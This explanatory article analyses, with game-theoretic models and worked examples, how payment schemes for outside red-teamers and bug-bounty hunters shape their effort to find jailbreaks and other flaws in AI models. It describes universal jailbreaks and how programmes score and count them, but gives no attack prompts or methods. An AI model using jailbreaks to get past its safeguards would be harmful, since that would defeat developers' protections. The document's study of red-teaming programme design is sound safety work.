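# How Much Effort Outside Testers Put into Finding Failures in AI Models

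## Outside testers of AI models and the game they play

AI developers routinely ask outsiders to look for failures in their models. The practice borrows from computer security, where firms have for years invited strangers to find holes in their software before criminals do. Developers usually call it red-teaming when they commission the work and a bug bounty when they pay only for results. Here, a tester is any of these outsiders, working alone or in a team, and a flaw is any failure that a programme's organiser will pay to hear about.

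For a language model, the flaw is often a jailbreak, which is an input, or a recipe for writing inputs, that gets past the model's safeguards and draws out an answer the developer meant it to withhold. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably defeats the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and yields detailed, specific harmful information. The paper singles out universal jailbreaks because an untrained person who wants to carry out a long technical process needs many correct answers and cannot check them.

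Organisers have to turn that definition into a score. Anthropic gave its testers ten forbidden questions and looked for a report in which the model answered all ten with at least half the detail it gives without safeguards. A successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), keeps the 50% mark but uses eight questions. Two programmes that report on universal jailbreaks can therefore be counting slightly different things.

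### Paying for time, for rank or for finds

Organisers pay testers in three main ways, and the difference lies in what the money is for.

Contracted red-teamers are paid for their time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has worked this way with outsiders since 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine. Staff decide which risks to examine and recruit people with matching backgrounds. For the language model GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences and cybersecurity, among other fields, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 to misinformation and bias. They also choose which version of the model to provide, since testing an early version without safeguards answers different questions from testing the finished product. They supply an interface and instructions, collect written findings in a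 set format, and turn some of those findings into automated tests. When OpenAI recruited a standing network of testers in 2023, it told applicants that as little as five hours in a year would be useful and promised to compensate members for time spent on projects, whether or not they found anything. OpenAI states the principle most directly for outside organisations that assess its models. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it offers every assessor compensation and never makes payment depend on the result.

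Contests pay testers according to their rank. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan AI held on its public platform in March and April 2025, sponsored by several developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The organisers fixed a prize pool of $171,800 in advance and divided it by leaderboard, rewarding the number of successful breaks, speed, and being first to break a model, so each contestant's earnings depended on how the others did.

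A bounty is a reward that the organiser pays only for an accepted report of a flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's programmes for ordinary software, points out that no contract covers the searcher's time. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, and its reviewers set the sum after reading the report, adding bonuses or deducting penalties. The conditions for acceptance can be strict. For one class of attack on its AI agents, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires that the bad behaviour recur at least half the time, and for harms outside its list it requires evidence of plausible and material harm.

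These arrangements differ in who bears the risk of a fruitless search. An organiser who pays by the hour bears all of it, while under a bounty the tester does, and the organiser pays nothing for a month of work that finds no failures. A contest organiser knows the total bill beforehand, and the contestants bear the risk of losing to one another. Real programmes also mix these forms. Anthropic called its programme a bounty but tied pay to the tester's success rate on the ten questions, so a tester could earn something without achieving the full universal jailbreak. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to mere appeals to contribute to AI safety.

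Contests and bounties also differ in who can take part. Public programmes, such as the Gray Swan contest, admit anyone who accepts the rules. In a private programme, the organiser chooses whom to invite. Anthropic invited 405 people to its private programme through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms.

### Who knows what

Testers know the reward rule less exactly than the organiser who wrote it, because a table of maximum rewards leaves reviewers considerable discretion over how much to award.

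Each tester knows roughly how many hours they can spare for the search, what other work they would give up, and how good they are at finding failures. The organiser and rival testers don't know these things. Economists call this private information, meaning a fact that affects the outcome and that one participant knows, while the others can only assign probabilities to it. The effort required also changes over time. Ahmad and colleagues expect that a jailbreak may take more effort to produce as models become more robust.

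Testers may search for a flaw without anyone knowing whether it exists. Wang and colleagues list this uncertainty, together with luck, differences in skill and the unknown time a discovery takes, among the reasons why effort and pay are loosely connected in bounty work.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a crowd that an organiser invites to search for a single object, with software vulnerabilities as one of the main examples. Each person has a private cost of searching, drawn at random from a distribution everyone knows, and decides whether to search. Anyone who searches finds the object with a certain probability, and if several people find it, one of them is chosen at random to get the prize. Only the costs are secret; everyone knows how many people the organiser has invited and how hard the object is to find. When the model also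 allows testers to differ in skill, it treats each tester's skill as common knowledge, which is far more than strangers in a real programme could know about one another. These simplifications make definite answers possible, but the answers deserve somewhat less confidence as a result.

Even so, the model fits the organiser's real problem. The organiser chooses and announces a sum of money, and must work out how much searching it will buy when each tester's cost of searching and the value they place on a find are both hidden. The rest of the subject follows from this problem, and a case with two testers is enough to show why it is hard.

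### Two testers and one bounty

Suppose an organiser offers $1,000 for one flaw, and two testers, Ana and Ben, are each deciding whether to look for it. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that the flaw exists and that anyone who searches will find it. If both find it, a coin toss decides who gets the money. Searching costs each tester either $300 or $700, with even odds. Each knows their own cost but not the other's.

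If Ana's cost is $300, she should go in whatever Ben does, because she collects $1,000 if he stays out and $500 on average if he searches. If her cost is $700, she gains $300 when Ben stays out and loses $200 on average when he searches. She breaks even when he is 60% likely to search, so she should go in if the probability is lower and stay out if it is higher.

Ana's best response is the plan that leaves her best off on average, given Ben's plan. Each plan has to cover both a low and a high search cost, because neither tester knows which one the other faces. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, so neither tester gains by changing plan alone. When players have private information, it is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

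In one equilibrium, Ana always searches and Ben searches only when his cost is $300. With a cost of $700, Ben stays out because he is certain Ana will search. Ana searches even at $700 because she expects Ben to search only half the time, which is below her break-even rate of 60%. Swapping their names gives a second equilibrium. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, both always search at $300 and search 20% of the time at $700. Each then searches 60% of the time overall, which makes a rival with a $700 cost indifferent between searching and staying out.

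In a lopsided equilibrium, an average of 1.5 testers search, and the testers always find the flaw because one of them always searches. In the even-handed equilibrium, an average of 1.2 testers search, and the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 84%. The bounty and the costs are the same in both, so the organiser cannot predict how much search $1,000 will buy without knowing which equilibrium the testers have settled into.

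With other rewards the difficulty disappears. At $900, a high-cost tester stays out even if the rival searches only half the time, so there is a single equilibrium, in which one tester searches on average and the flaw is found 75% of the time. At $1,500, both always search. Between these two amounts, a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose the organiser raises the bounty from $1,000 to $1,100 and the testers happen to switch from a lopsided equilibrium to the even-handed one. The average number of searchers then falls from 1.5 to about 1.45, and the chance of finding the flaw falls from 100% to 93%. An observer would wrongly conclude that the higher bounty had discouraged testers.

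This is why theorists care whether an equilibrium is unique. Gersbach and colleagues construct a two-tester case with infinitely many equilibria. Their figures imply that the expected number of searchers is 1.2 in every one of them, while the chance of a find ranges from 84% to 88%. For their main results, they exclude such cases with an assumption about how sharply one tester's best response reacts to a change in another's plan. Under that assumption, and a second which ensures that testers search at some levels of cost and not at others, all testers follow the same plan and each reward leads to one prediction. But an organiser cannot directly check the first assumption, because whether it holds depends on how private costs are spread across the crowd.

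### Entry, effort and finds

"How much search" can mean whether a tester searches at all (entry), how many hours or attempts the tester puts in (effort), or how many failures the tester finds, possibly none (finds). According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people entered the Gray Swan contest, made about 1.8 million attempts, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. That is an average of about 900 attempts per person and one success in every 29 attempts.

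Testers in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak, despite spending what Sharma and colleagues estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The interval is wide because Anthropic was not paying for testers' time and had to estimate the hours from usage logs, calibrated against what testers said about their own time. It can also be hard to tell whether someone took part at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* excludes from its count of testing queries any users whose requests the safeguards refused 5% of the time or less, because they may be using their access for something other than testing.

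Finds are easier to count, but they are a poor measure of effort. Feffer and colleagues gave one AI system, acting as the attacker, 45 different sets of instructions and kept its method and settings the same. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, it succeeded more often with instructions that contained examples and less often with instructions that spelled out a definition of harm. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown, though a developer who briefs people badly should probably expect something similar. The count also depends on how the organiser checks reports. One report to Anthropic looked like a universal jailbreak until investigators traced it to a fault in the surrounding software rather than in the safeguards under test. Wang and colleagues note that most reports at Google lead to no confirmed bug, and that reviewers merge those that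 describe the same underlying problem.

Theorists tend to study entry and effort separately. In traditional contest models, each player chooses how much effort to make. Gersbach and colleagues reduce this to a choice of whether to search at all, arguing that starting a search usually carries a large fixed cost and that many searchers put in as much effort as they can once they start. The first claim is plausible for AI models, since a tester has to learn how an unfamiliar set of safeguards behaves before they can make progress. The second claim is shakier, because someone who tries a bounty for an evening and someone who spends a month on it have both entered. If neither reports anything, the organiser can't tell how much effort each made.

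## Whether to search at all when costs are private

In the *Crowdsearch* model, a tester's plan specifies whether to search at each private cost the tester might have. Gersbach and colleagues write n for the number of testers the organiser invites, V for the prize and q for the find probability, which is the chance that a tester who searches finds the flaw. At first, q is the same for everyone. Each tester's private cost c is an independent draw from a distribution F, and F(c) is the probability that a tester's cost is c or less.

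In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024), the cost of searching includes the time a tester needs to read and understand the software, write a program and set up an environment for the attack. It also includes whatever the tester gives up by not joining other bounty programmes.

### Why every plan comes down to a threshold

Suppose that k rivals search alongside Ana, one of the two testers from the earlier example. At least one of the k + 1 searchers finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(k+1), and each of them is equally likely to end up with the prize. Ana's chance of winning is therefore

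p(k) = [1 − (1 − q)^(k+1)] / (k + 1).

With a find probability of 0.5, she wins 50% of the time when she searches alone, 37.5% against one rival and about 29% against two. She doesn't know k, because it depends on costs she can't see, so she averages p(k) over the possible numbers of rivals who search. That average, Ψ, is her chance of winning if she searches, given her rivals' plans.

Her expected gain from searching is VΨ − c. Ψ doesn't depend on her own cost, because she can't infer anything about her rivals' costs from it, so each extra dollar of cost lowers her gain by a dollar. If searching is worthwhile at a cost of $4,000, it is also worthwhile at $3,000. Any best response therefore has a cost threshold, and she searches if her cost is at or below it and stays out if her cost is above it. At the threshold she is indifferent, and her choice there doesn't matter because a cost of exactly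 that amount has probability zero.

The argument depends on costs being independent. Suppose Ana and Ben always face the same cost, perhaps because new safeguards are equally awkward for everybody. The prize is $10,000, and each has a 0.5 probability of finding a failure if they search. At any cost between $3,750 and $5,000, a lone searcher makes money on average, but if both search, each loses money on average. They could settle on Ana searching alone at costs up to $4,400 in that range and Ben searching alone at higher ones. Ben then stays out at $4,000 but searches at $4,500, so he isn't following a rule of searching whenever the cost is below some threshold. Real testers' costs are probably correlated, though far from perfectly.

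Thresholds also appear outside bounties. In *Entry Games under Private Information*, Espín-Sánchez and Parra (2019) study firms that decide whether to enter a market. They prove that every equilibrium consists of cutoffs, even when a rival's private information affects a firm's profits after entry.

### The threshold when everyone uses the same one

If all n testers use the threshold c*, each of them searches with probability F(c*) and finds the flaw with probability qF(c*). The success probability, meaning the chance that at least one tester finds a flaw that exists, is 1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n. Somebody wins whenever somebody finds it, and the testers are alike before they learn their costs, so each wins with one nth of that probability. A tester can win only by searching, which happens with probability F(c*). Dividing by F(c*) gives the chance of winning for a tester who does search:

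Ψ(c*) = [1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n] / [nF(c*)].

This is the success probability divided by the average number of searchers. A tester whose cost sits exactly at the threshold must break even, which gives the condition for equilibrium:

c* = V·Ψ(c*).

As the threshold rises, the left side rises and the right side falls because more rivals search, so the two can be equal at only one point. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* also describes two boundary cases. If a lone searcher with the lowest possible cost would not expect a profit, nobody searches. If the tester with the highest possible cost would still search when all the others do, everybody searches. One equilibrium with a common threshold therefore always exists, and the paper covers only that equilibrium.

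Suppose two testers, Ana and Ben, have costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, a find probability of 0.5 and a prize of $10,000. Searching is worth $5,000 to Ana if Ben stays out and $3,750 if he searches. If Ben searches only when his cost is below b, he searches with probability b/10,000, so Ana's best threshold is 5,000 − 0.125b. When both use the same threshold c*, 1.125c* = 5,000, so c* is about $4,444. Each tester then searches about 44% of the time and finds the flaw about 22% of the time, and at least one of them finds it about 40% of the time.

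No tester has searched in just over half of the cases where the flaw is not found. On average, the organiser pays out $3,951 and the testers spend $1,975 on searching. The difference goes to testers with low costs, because the organiser cannot tell them apart from the rest and has to offer everyone the same sum.

The threshold rises with the prize and with the probability of finding a failure. It falls as the number of testers grows, and adding a third tester with the same prospects lowers it to about $4,055. The extra tester may not make success more likely, because each tester then searches less often.

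Doubt about whether the flaw exists also lowers the threshold. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* multiplies the prize for each flaw by the probability that the flaw exists, and everyone holds the same estimate of that probability. If Ana and Ben think there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, their threshold drops to $2,353, and they find the flaw only 22% of the time when it does exist. Testers will therefore search less for flaws in a model with a reputation for being safe if the bounty is the same.

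### When that threshold is the only equilibrium

The calculation so far assumed that everyone uses the same threshold. Gersbach and colleagues set out to prove that this is the only possible outcome, using two assumptions.

Given the other testers' thresholds, a tester's best threshold is VΨ, which falls when any rival's threshold rises. One assumption, the slope assumption, is that Ψ never falls by exactly 1/V per dollar increase in a rival's threshold, for any rival and any set of thresholds. This means that raising a rival's threshold by a dollar may lower a tester's best threshold by 50 cents or by two dollars, but never by exactly one dollar.

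The range assumption keeps the common threshold strictly between the lowest and highest possible costs. The lowest possible cost must be below qV, so that a tester with that cost would search if nobody else did. The highest must be above V[1 − (1 − q)^n]/n, so that a tester with that cost would stay out if everybody else searched. Gersbach and colleagues state that, under these two assumptions, the unique equilibrium is for all testers to use the threshold c* that solves c* = V·Ψ(c*).

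Suppose that in equilibrium Ana's threshold were $3,000 and Ben's were $5,000, both strictly inside the range of costs. Then $3,000 would be the best response to $5,000, and $5,000 the best response to $3,000. Since the two testers are alike, they share one best-response curve, and both points would lie on it. Between those points, a tester's own threshold falls by $2,000 as the rival's rises by $2,000, so the average slope is minus one. A smooth curve must equal its average slope somewhere in between, but the slope assumption rules out a slope of minus one. With more testers, the same argument applies to the lowest and highest thresholds, with all the others held fixed. Every tester must therefore use the same threshold, and only one common threshold solves the condition.

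In another example, q = 1, V = $20,000, and two testers have costs spread evenly between $12,000 and $18,000. Each extra dollar on Ben's threshold lowers Ana's best threshold by about $1.67, never by exactly $1, so the slope assumption holds. The range assumption also holds, because $12,000 is below $20,000 and $18,000 is above $10,000. The common threshold is $15,000, each tester searches half the time, and the success probability is 75%.

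But suppose that Ana always searches. If Ben also searches, his half-chance at the prize is worth $10,000, less than his lowest possible cost, so he never searches. Ana then collects $20,000 for certain, more than her highest possible cost, so she always benefits from searching. This is an equilibrium with a success probability of 100%, and there is another in which Ben always searches and Ana never does. On average, one tester searches in each of these equilibria, but in the symmetric one there is a 25% chance that neither searches and the flaw goes unfound.

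The example meets both assumptions as Gersbach and colleagues print them but contradicts their conclusion. Their proof starts from thresholds that all lie strictly inside the range of costs, and a tester at the threshold must break even only in that case. Ana's threshold in the lopsided equilibrium is $18,000, the top of the range, and at that cost she still expects to gain $2,000, so the step that subtracts one break-even condition from the other does not apply to her. The range assumption doesn't close this gap, because it rules out only the cases where everybody always searches or nobody ever does. The proof therefore establishes only that, under the two assumptions, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one in which every tester's threshold lies strictly inside the range. Arbitrum's *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a plain-language summary of the project,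 does mention that asymmetric equilibria occur in some circumstances with evenly spread costs.

The result holds under a stricter slope assumption, namely that an extra dollar on a rival's threshold always lowers a tester's best threshold by less than a dollar. If two testers' thresholds differed by $2,000, those same thresholds, as best responses, would have to differ by less than $2,000, which is impossible. The argument also covers thresholds at the ends of the range, because cutting off a best response at the lowest or highest possible cost cannot move two thresholds further apart. All testers must therefore use the same threshold, wherever it lies.

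With evenly spread costs, the stricter assumption is that the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs exceeds q²V/2, the amount by which a rival who is certain to search lowers a lone searcher's expected prize. If it does, there is only one equilibrium. This rule works for any number of testers, because the first rival lowers the expected prize more than any later one does. In the $10,000 example, a rival who is certain to search lowers Ana's expected prize by $1,250 and the spread of costs is $10,000, so the equilibrium that gives the 40% prediction is the only one. In the $20,000 example, such a rival lowers it by $10,000 and the spread is only $6,000, so the condition fails. Widening the range of costs to $9,000–21,000 removes the lopsided equilibria, while the common threshold stays at $15,000 and success at 75%.

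When costs are unevenly distributed, their local concentration matters as well as their overall range. In Gersbach and colleagues' case with infinitely many equilibria, 40% of testers have costs in the middle seventh of the range, which makes the slope exactly minus one there. Costs were even more concentrated in the earlier example of a $1,000 bounty, with half of all testers at exactly $300 and the other half at exactly $700.

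*Equilibrium uniqueness in entry games with private information* (Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang, 2023) gives similar sufficient conditions for a single equilibrium in market entry when firms differ from one another. In the two-firm version that Espín-Sánchez and Parra present, a firm with a good enough private draw must want to enter even against a rival who is sure to enter. The $12,000–18,000 example fails this condition because the prize is worth only $10,000 against such a rival, which is less than anyone's cost.

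Their other requirement is that a certain ratio stay below one. For a bounty, the ratio at cost c is the drop in the expected prize when a rival is sure to search, multiplied by the density of costs at c and divided by the share of testers whose costs exceed c. Across the costs at which a tester might search, the ratio is at most 0.25 in the $10,000 example and at least 1.67 in the $20,000 example. Espín-Sánchez and Parra also work through a case in which private values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a rival's entry lowers profit by 4. In that case, a standard deviation above 3.876 guarantees a single equilibrium.

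Researchers can check such a condition when they have estimates of the hidden distributions. Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang (2018), in *Supplemental Material to Equilibrium Uniqueness in Entry Games with Private Information*, use earlier researchers' estimates to check it for an auction with a logger and a miller as possible bidders. They find that the ratio stays below one throughout. They also show that at least one equilibrium always exists in their setting, because each firm's best cutoff varies continuously with its rivals' cutoffs and stays within fixed limits.

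Even without an estimate of how costs vary across the crowd, a bounty organiser can judge that rival equilibria are unlikely for very hard flaws, because q²V/2 shrinks fast as the find probability q falls. At q = 0.05 and a prize of $20,000, it is $25, and costs in any real crowd surely vary by far more than that. Rival equilibria are mainly a problem for flaws that most competent searchers would find, because a second searcher largely duplicates the first. Universal jailbreaks in a well-defended model are probably much harder to find, so the symmetric threshold should be more useful for predicting who will look for them.

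Where several equilibria exist, the symmetric one is the natural guess for strangers, who have no way to agree on which of them should stay out. But it can be unstable. In the $20,000 example, if Ana raises her threshold by $300, Ben's best reply is to lower his by $500, and Ana's best reply to that is a threshold $833 above her original one. The steps keep growing until one of them always searches and the other never does. The model doesn't include these rounds of adjustment, but testers who meet in repeated programmes and can see a public leaderboard might well go through something similar. The choice of equilibrium matters most for predictions about who takes part. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) shows this for firms that enter and leave a market over time, where the predicted effect of an entry subsidy on particular firms can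 depend heavily on which equilibrium the analyst selects.

### Rewards the organiser cannot see

So far the model has assumed that the prize is worth the same to every tester. In practice, only some testers pay tax on it, and some would do the work for fun. The model can account for much of this variation without a second hidden variable.

Suppose each dollar of bounty is worth θ dollars to a tester after taxes and fees. The tester searches if θVΨ is at least c, or equivalently if c/θ is at most VΨ. The ratio c/θ replaces the cost c, and F becomes the distribution of that ratio across the crowd. For example, suppose the threshold VΨ is $4,444. Ana has a cost of $4,000 and keeps the whole prize, so she searches. Ben's cost is only $3,000, but he keeps 60 cents of each dollar, so his ratio is $5,000 and he doesn't search.

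The value a tester gets from enjoyment or practice is subtracted from the cost of searching. If a tester with a cost of $6,000 gets $2,000 worth of pleasure or practice from the search, the net cost is $4,000, and the tester searches. The net cost can be negative for someone who would search without a bounty. Gersbach and colleagues allow for this and find that the condition for the equilibrium threshold keeps the same form.

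If both testers in the $10,000 example get $2,000 worth of enjoyment from searching, their net costs run from −$2,000 to $8,000. The threshold for net cost falls slightly to $4,222 because rivals search more often. Each tester searches 62% of the time instead of 44%, and the success probability rises from 40% to 53%. Without a bounty, each tester would still search 20% of the time and the success probability would be 19%, so an organiser who credited the $10,000 with the full 53% would overrate its effect.

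Reputation is harder to classify, because its effect depends on who gets the credit. If the organiser publicly thanks every finder, a tester expects q times the value of that credit regardless of how many others find the flaw, and this amount is subtracted from the cost, as enjoyment is. If only the tester who wins the money gets the credit, its value adds to the prize. Suppose, in this second case, the credit is worth $5,000 to Ben. A $10,000 bounty is then worth 1.5 times its face value to him, and a $20,000 bounty only 1.25 times, so his ratio of cost to value changes when the organiser changes the bounty. An organiser who measured the distribution of ratios at one reward and reused it at another would make a mistake, and would tend to overestimate the response to a raise. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that organisers could issue certificates of success, which testers could use to get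 into later programmes. These certificates would create this kind of reward.

Combining everything into one number has a practical advantage, since the uniqueness results of Espín-Sánchez and colleagues are for games in which each player has a single piece of private information. But it also limits what an organiser can learn from watching who enters. A tester who has a cost of $4,000 and gets no pleasure from the work makes the same choice at every bounty as one who has a cost of $6,000 and gets $2,000 of pleasure from it.

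### Testers who differ in skill

Private costs capture one kind of ability, since a skilled tester can do the same search in less time. But some people will find a flaw that others would miss however long they looked. Gersbach and colleagues therefore extend the model to give each tester their own probability of finding a flaw. Everyone knows these probabilities, while costs stay private.

Each tester then has a different threshold. Gersbach and colleagues state that in an equilibrium with interior thresholds, testers who are more likely to find the flaw have higher thresholds, because a better chance at the prize justifies a higher cost. If the prize is still $10,000 and costs still range from $0 to $10,000, Ana, with a find probability of 0.8, searches at costs up to $7,891, while Ben, with a find probability of 0.2, searches only at costs up to $1,369. The success probability is 64%, compared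 with 40% when both have a find probability of 0.5. The average skill is the same in both cases, but the better searcher does most of the searching in the unequal pair.

This ordering can fail when there is more than one equilibrium. In the example with a $20,000 prize and costs between $12,000 and $18,000, suppose Ana's find probability is 1 and Ben's is 0.95. If Ben always searches, Ana's expected prize is $10,500, which is below her lowest possible cost, so she never searches. Ben, the weaker tester, then expects $19,000 from searching alone, which is above his highest possible cost, so he keeps searching. Espín-Sánchez and Parra prove that with two firms, there is always an equilibrium in which the stronger one enters more readily. They measure a firm's strength by the cutoff at which it would break even if its rival used the same cutoff. They need the ratio condition to show that the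 ordered equilibrium is the only one.

Differences in cost have a similar effect. If everyone knows that Ben's costs tend to be higher than Ana's, Ana's threshold is at least as high as his, because she expects less competition from him than he does from her. Gersbach and colleagues assume that every tester's costs come from the same distribution, and argue that this is natural when testers do not know who the others are. That argument is weaker when a public leaderboard shows testers who they are competing against.

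When skill is known, the organiser can also choose whom to invite. Gersbach and colleagues argue that admitting only testers above some level of skill, or only those below it, can raise or lower the success probability. They start from cases in which a larger crowd of equally skilled testers finds the flaw less often than a smaller one. Making the skills very slightly unequal doesn't change which crowd does better, so excluding some testers may help or hurt, depending on how many remain. The argument shows what is possible when skills are nearly equal, and it gives little reason to doubt that an organiser should prefer strong testers when the differences are large.

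Gersbach and colleagues do not solve the model for private find probabilities, but the earlier method solves part of this problem. A tester's chance of winning is their find probability multiplied by the chance that they are the one paid if they find a failure. Each tester therefore compares the prize with the ratio of their cost to their find probability, so a tester with a cost of $6,000 and a find probability of 0.8 makes the same decision as one with a cost of $1,500 and a find probability of 0.2. If each tester's cost and skill are drawn as a pair, independently of other testers' pairs, from one known distribution, a common threshold for this ratio solves the game. The table compares public and private skill in the $10,000 example.

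| Find probabilities of the two testers | Cost thresholds | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8, known to both | $6,061 each | 73% |
| 0.8 and 0.2, known to both | $7,891 and $1,369 | 64% |
| 0.2 and 0.2, known to both | $1,961 each | 8% |
| Each 0.8 or 0.2 with even odds, known only to the tester | $6,838 with 0.8; $1,709 with 0.2 | 50% |

If skills are public, the success probability averages 52% across the possible random pairs of testers, so secrecy lowers it by only about two or three percentage points here. A skilled tester who does not know that the rival is weak is a little less likely to search, and a weak tester who does not know that the rival is strong searches a little too often.

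Testers' skills are unlikely to be independent, which makes the problem harder. The probability that a tester finds a flaw depends on both the tester's skill and the flaw's difficulty, and nobody knows the difficulty beforehand. If Ana makes quick progress against a new model, she may be good at this, or the model may be weak, in which case Ben is making quick progress too. Better prospects for Ana can therefore mean stronger competition, so they no longer guarantee that she should search. The single-ratio solution then fails for the same reason that thresholds failed when Ana and Ben shared a cost. Even when skills are independent, the success probability depends on how cost and skill are related across testers, and the organiser cannot learn either from a count of who entered.

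## How hard to search once a tester has entered

The entry model treats an evening's work and a month's work as the same. Once testers choose how much effort to put in, the effect of a reward depends on how effort improves their odds of winning. In a lottery contest, a tester's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In an all-pay contest, whoever puts in the most effort wins for certain. In a race, the first tester to report the flaw wins the bounty.

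### Winning in proportion to effort

The economist Gordon Tullock first described the lottery contest in 1980. Each unit of effort works like a ticket in a draw. If Ana puts in effort x and her rivals put in a total of T, she wins with probability x/(x + T).

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs Ana c. A little more effort raises her chance of winning at the rate T/(x + T)², so she keeps working until T/(x + T)² = c. Now let Ana and Ben each have a unit cost of 1 or 2, with even odds, and let each know only their own. Write a for the effort of a tester with cost 1 and b for the effort of a tester with cost 2. Either of them meets a rival who puts in a half the time and b the other half, so the equilibrium has to satisfy

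1/(8a) + b/[2(a + b)²] = 1

a/[2(a + b)²] + 1/(8b) = 2.

The solution is a = 17/72 and b = 17/144, or about 0.236 and 0.118. A tester of either kind spends 23.6% of the prize, but the lower-cost kind gets twice as much effort for that money.

Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, gives a formula for the efforts when everyone's costs are public. Two testers with cost 1 put in 0.25 each, and two with cost 2 put in 0.125 each. If one has cost 1 and the other has cost 2, they put in 0.222 and 0.111. Testers work a little harder against a rival with the same cost than against one with a higher or lower cost. Averaged over the possible rivals, the efforts are 0.236 and 0.118, the same as when costs are private. Average efforts also match for any other two cost levels that are equally likely. *Rent Seeking with Private Values* (Malueg and Yates, 2004)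 reports a similar result for valuations of the prize. Contests with private and with public valuations are equally efficient, and the players are indifferent between them.

Malueg and Yates also find that players compete less hard when they are more likely to be unevenly matched. If each new set of safeguards were equally difficult for Ana and Ben, so that their costs were both 1 or both 2, their total effort would average 0.375, compared with 0.354 when their costs are independent.

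Adding a third tester makes total effort depend on whether costs are private or public. With three testers whose costs are again 1 or 2, total effort averages 0.485 when costs are private and 0.463 when they are public. Most of the difference comes from testers with high costs. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that, when costs are public and all three players value the prize equally, a player whose cost exceeds the sum of the other two costs puts in no effort. A tester with cost 2 who faces two rivals with cost 1 is exactly at that threshold and also puts in no effort. When costs are private, that tester can't tell how strong the rivals are and always puts in about 0.085. A leaderboard that reveals who is good might therefore reduce weaker testers' effort. But Wasser's numerical examples show that either kind of information can produce more effort, depending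 on how costs vary and how many players there are.

Wasser also considers players who don't know even their own costs, which is roughly the position of testers on their first day with an unfamiliar model. These players behave as if everyone had the average cost. In the two-tester example, each puts in 0.167, and total effort falls to 0.333. Wasser proves that not knowing one's own cost lowers expected total effort in general, compared with both private and public costs. It can still raise what the testers spend, from 47% of the prize to 50% in the example, because those with high costs work too much and those with low costs too little.

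### Conditions for a single equilibrium

The entry game could have lopsided equilibria, in which Ana always searched because Ben never did. The lottery contest has only one equilibrium when both testers have the same public cost c. Ana stops adding effort when Ben's effort equals c times the square of their total effort, and Ben stops when Ana's effort equals that same amount. Their efforts must therefore be equal, and only one level of effort satisfies both conditions. More generally, *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that if a contest with public costs and valuations has an equilibrium in which every player would do strictly worse by changing effort, it has no other equilibrium. This holds even if a mediator can recommend a joint plan to the players beforehand.

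Private costs made the question much harder. Fey (2008), in *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information*, proved, according to Wasser, that a symmetric equilibrium exists for two players whose private costs follow a uniform distribution. Dmitry Ryvkin's *Contests with private costs* (2010) covered more than two players. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2015) proved existence for a wide range of information structures, including some with infinitely many possible signals. None of these papers proves in general that the equilibrium is unique.

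Wasser (2013), in *Incomplete information in rent-seeking contests*, gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness in a variant of the lottery. In the 2010 version, each player's effort x counts as x + σ, where σ is a head start that everyone shares, such as work each player has already done in order to enter. In the plain lottery, if nobody else works, a tester can win for certain with any effort above zero, however small, so there is no best choice. Wasser's existence proof requires σ to be above zero, which removes this jump in the chance of winning.

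The most general theorem comes from Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*. They let each player's effort pass through an impact function, which converts effort into weight in the draw, and they allow finitely many possible states of the world. They prove that an equilibrium exists under these conditions:

- Each impact function is smooth, strictly increasing and concave, so that extra effort never adds weight at a growing rate.
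- Each cost function is smooth, strictly increasing and convex, so that extra effort never gets cheaper.
- In any state where the draw has the jump at zero, the number of players with money or time to spend is never exactly one.

A unique equilibrium requires a further condition on what each player knows. According to Ewerhart and Quartieri, the cases that satisfy it include independent private valuations, correlated private valuations and a prize worth the same unknown amount to everybody. When the condition holds, the equilibrium is unique even if players can randomise their efforts. An earlier paper by Christian Ewerhart, *Unique equilibrium in rent-seeking contests with a continuum of types*, covers costs that can take any value in a range. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) summarises that result as also requiring concave impact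 functions and allowing private information about either costs or valuations.

These theorems need much weaker assumptions than the uniqueness results about entry. They put no limit on how tightly costs may cluster, and they still hold when costs are correlated, although correlation could break the threshold rule for entry. Ewerhart and Quartieri can also represent uncertainty about how many rivals will turn up, by giving some players a budget of zero with some probability. But a small private programme may then violate the condition that the number of active players is never exactly one, unless the contest includes something like Wasser's head start.

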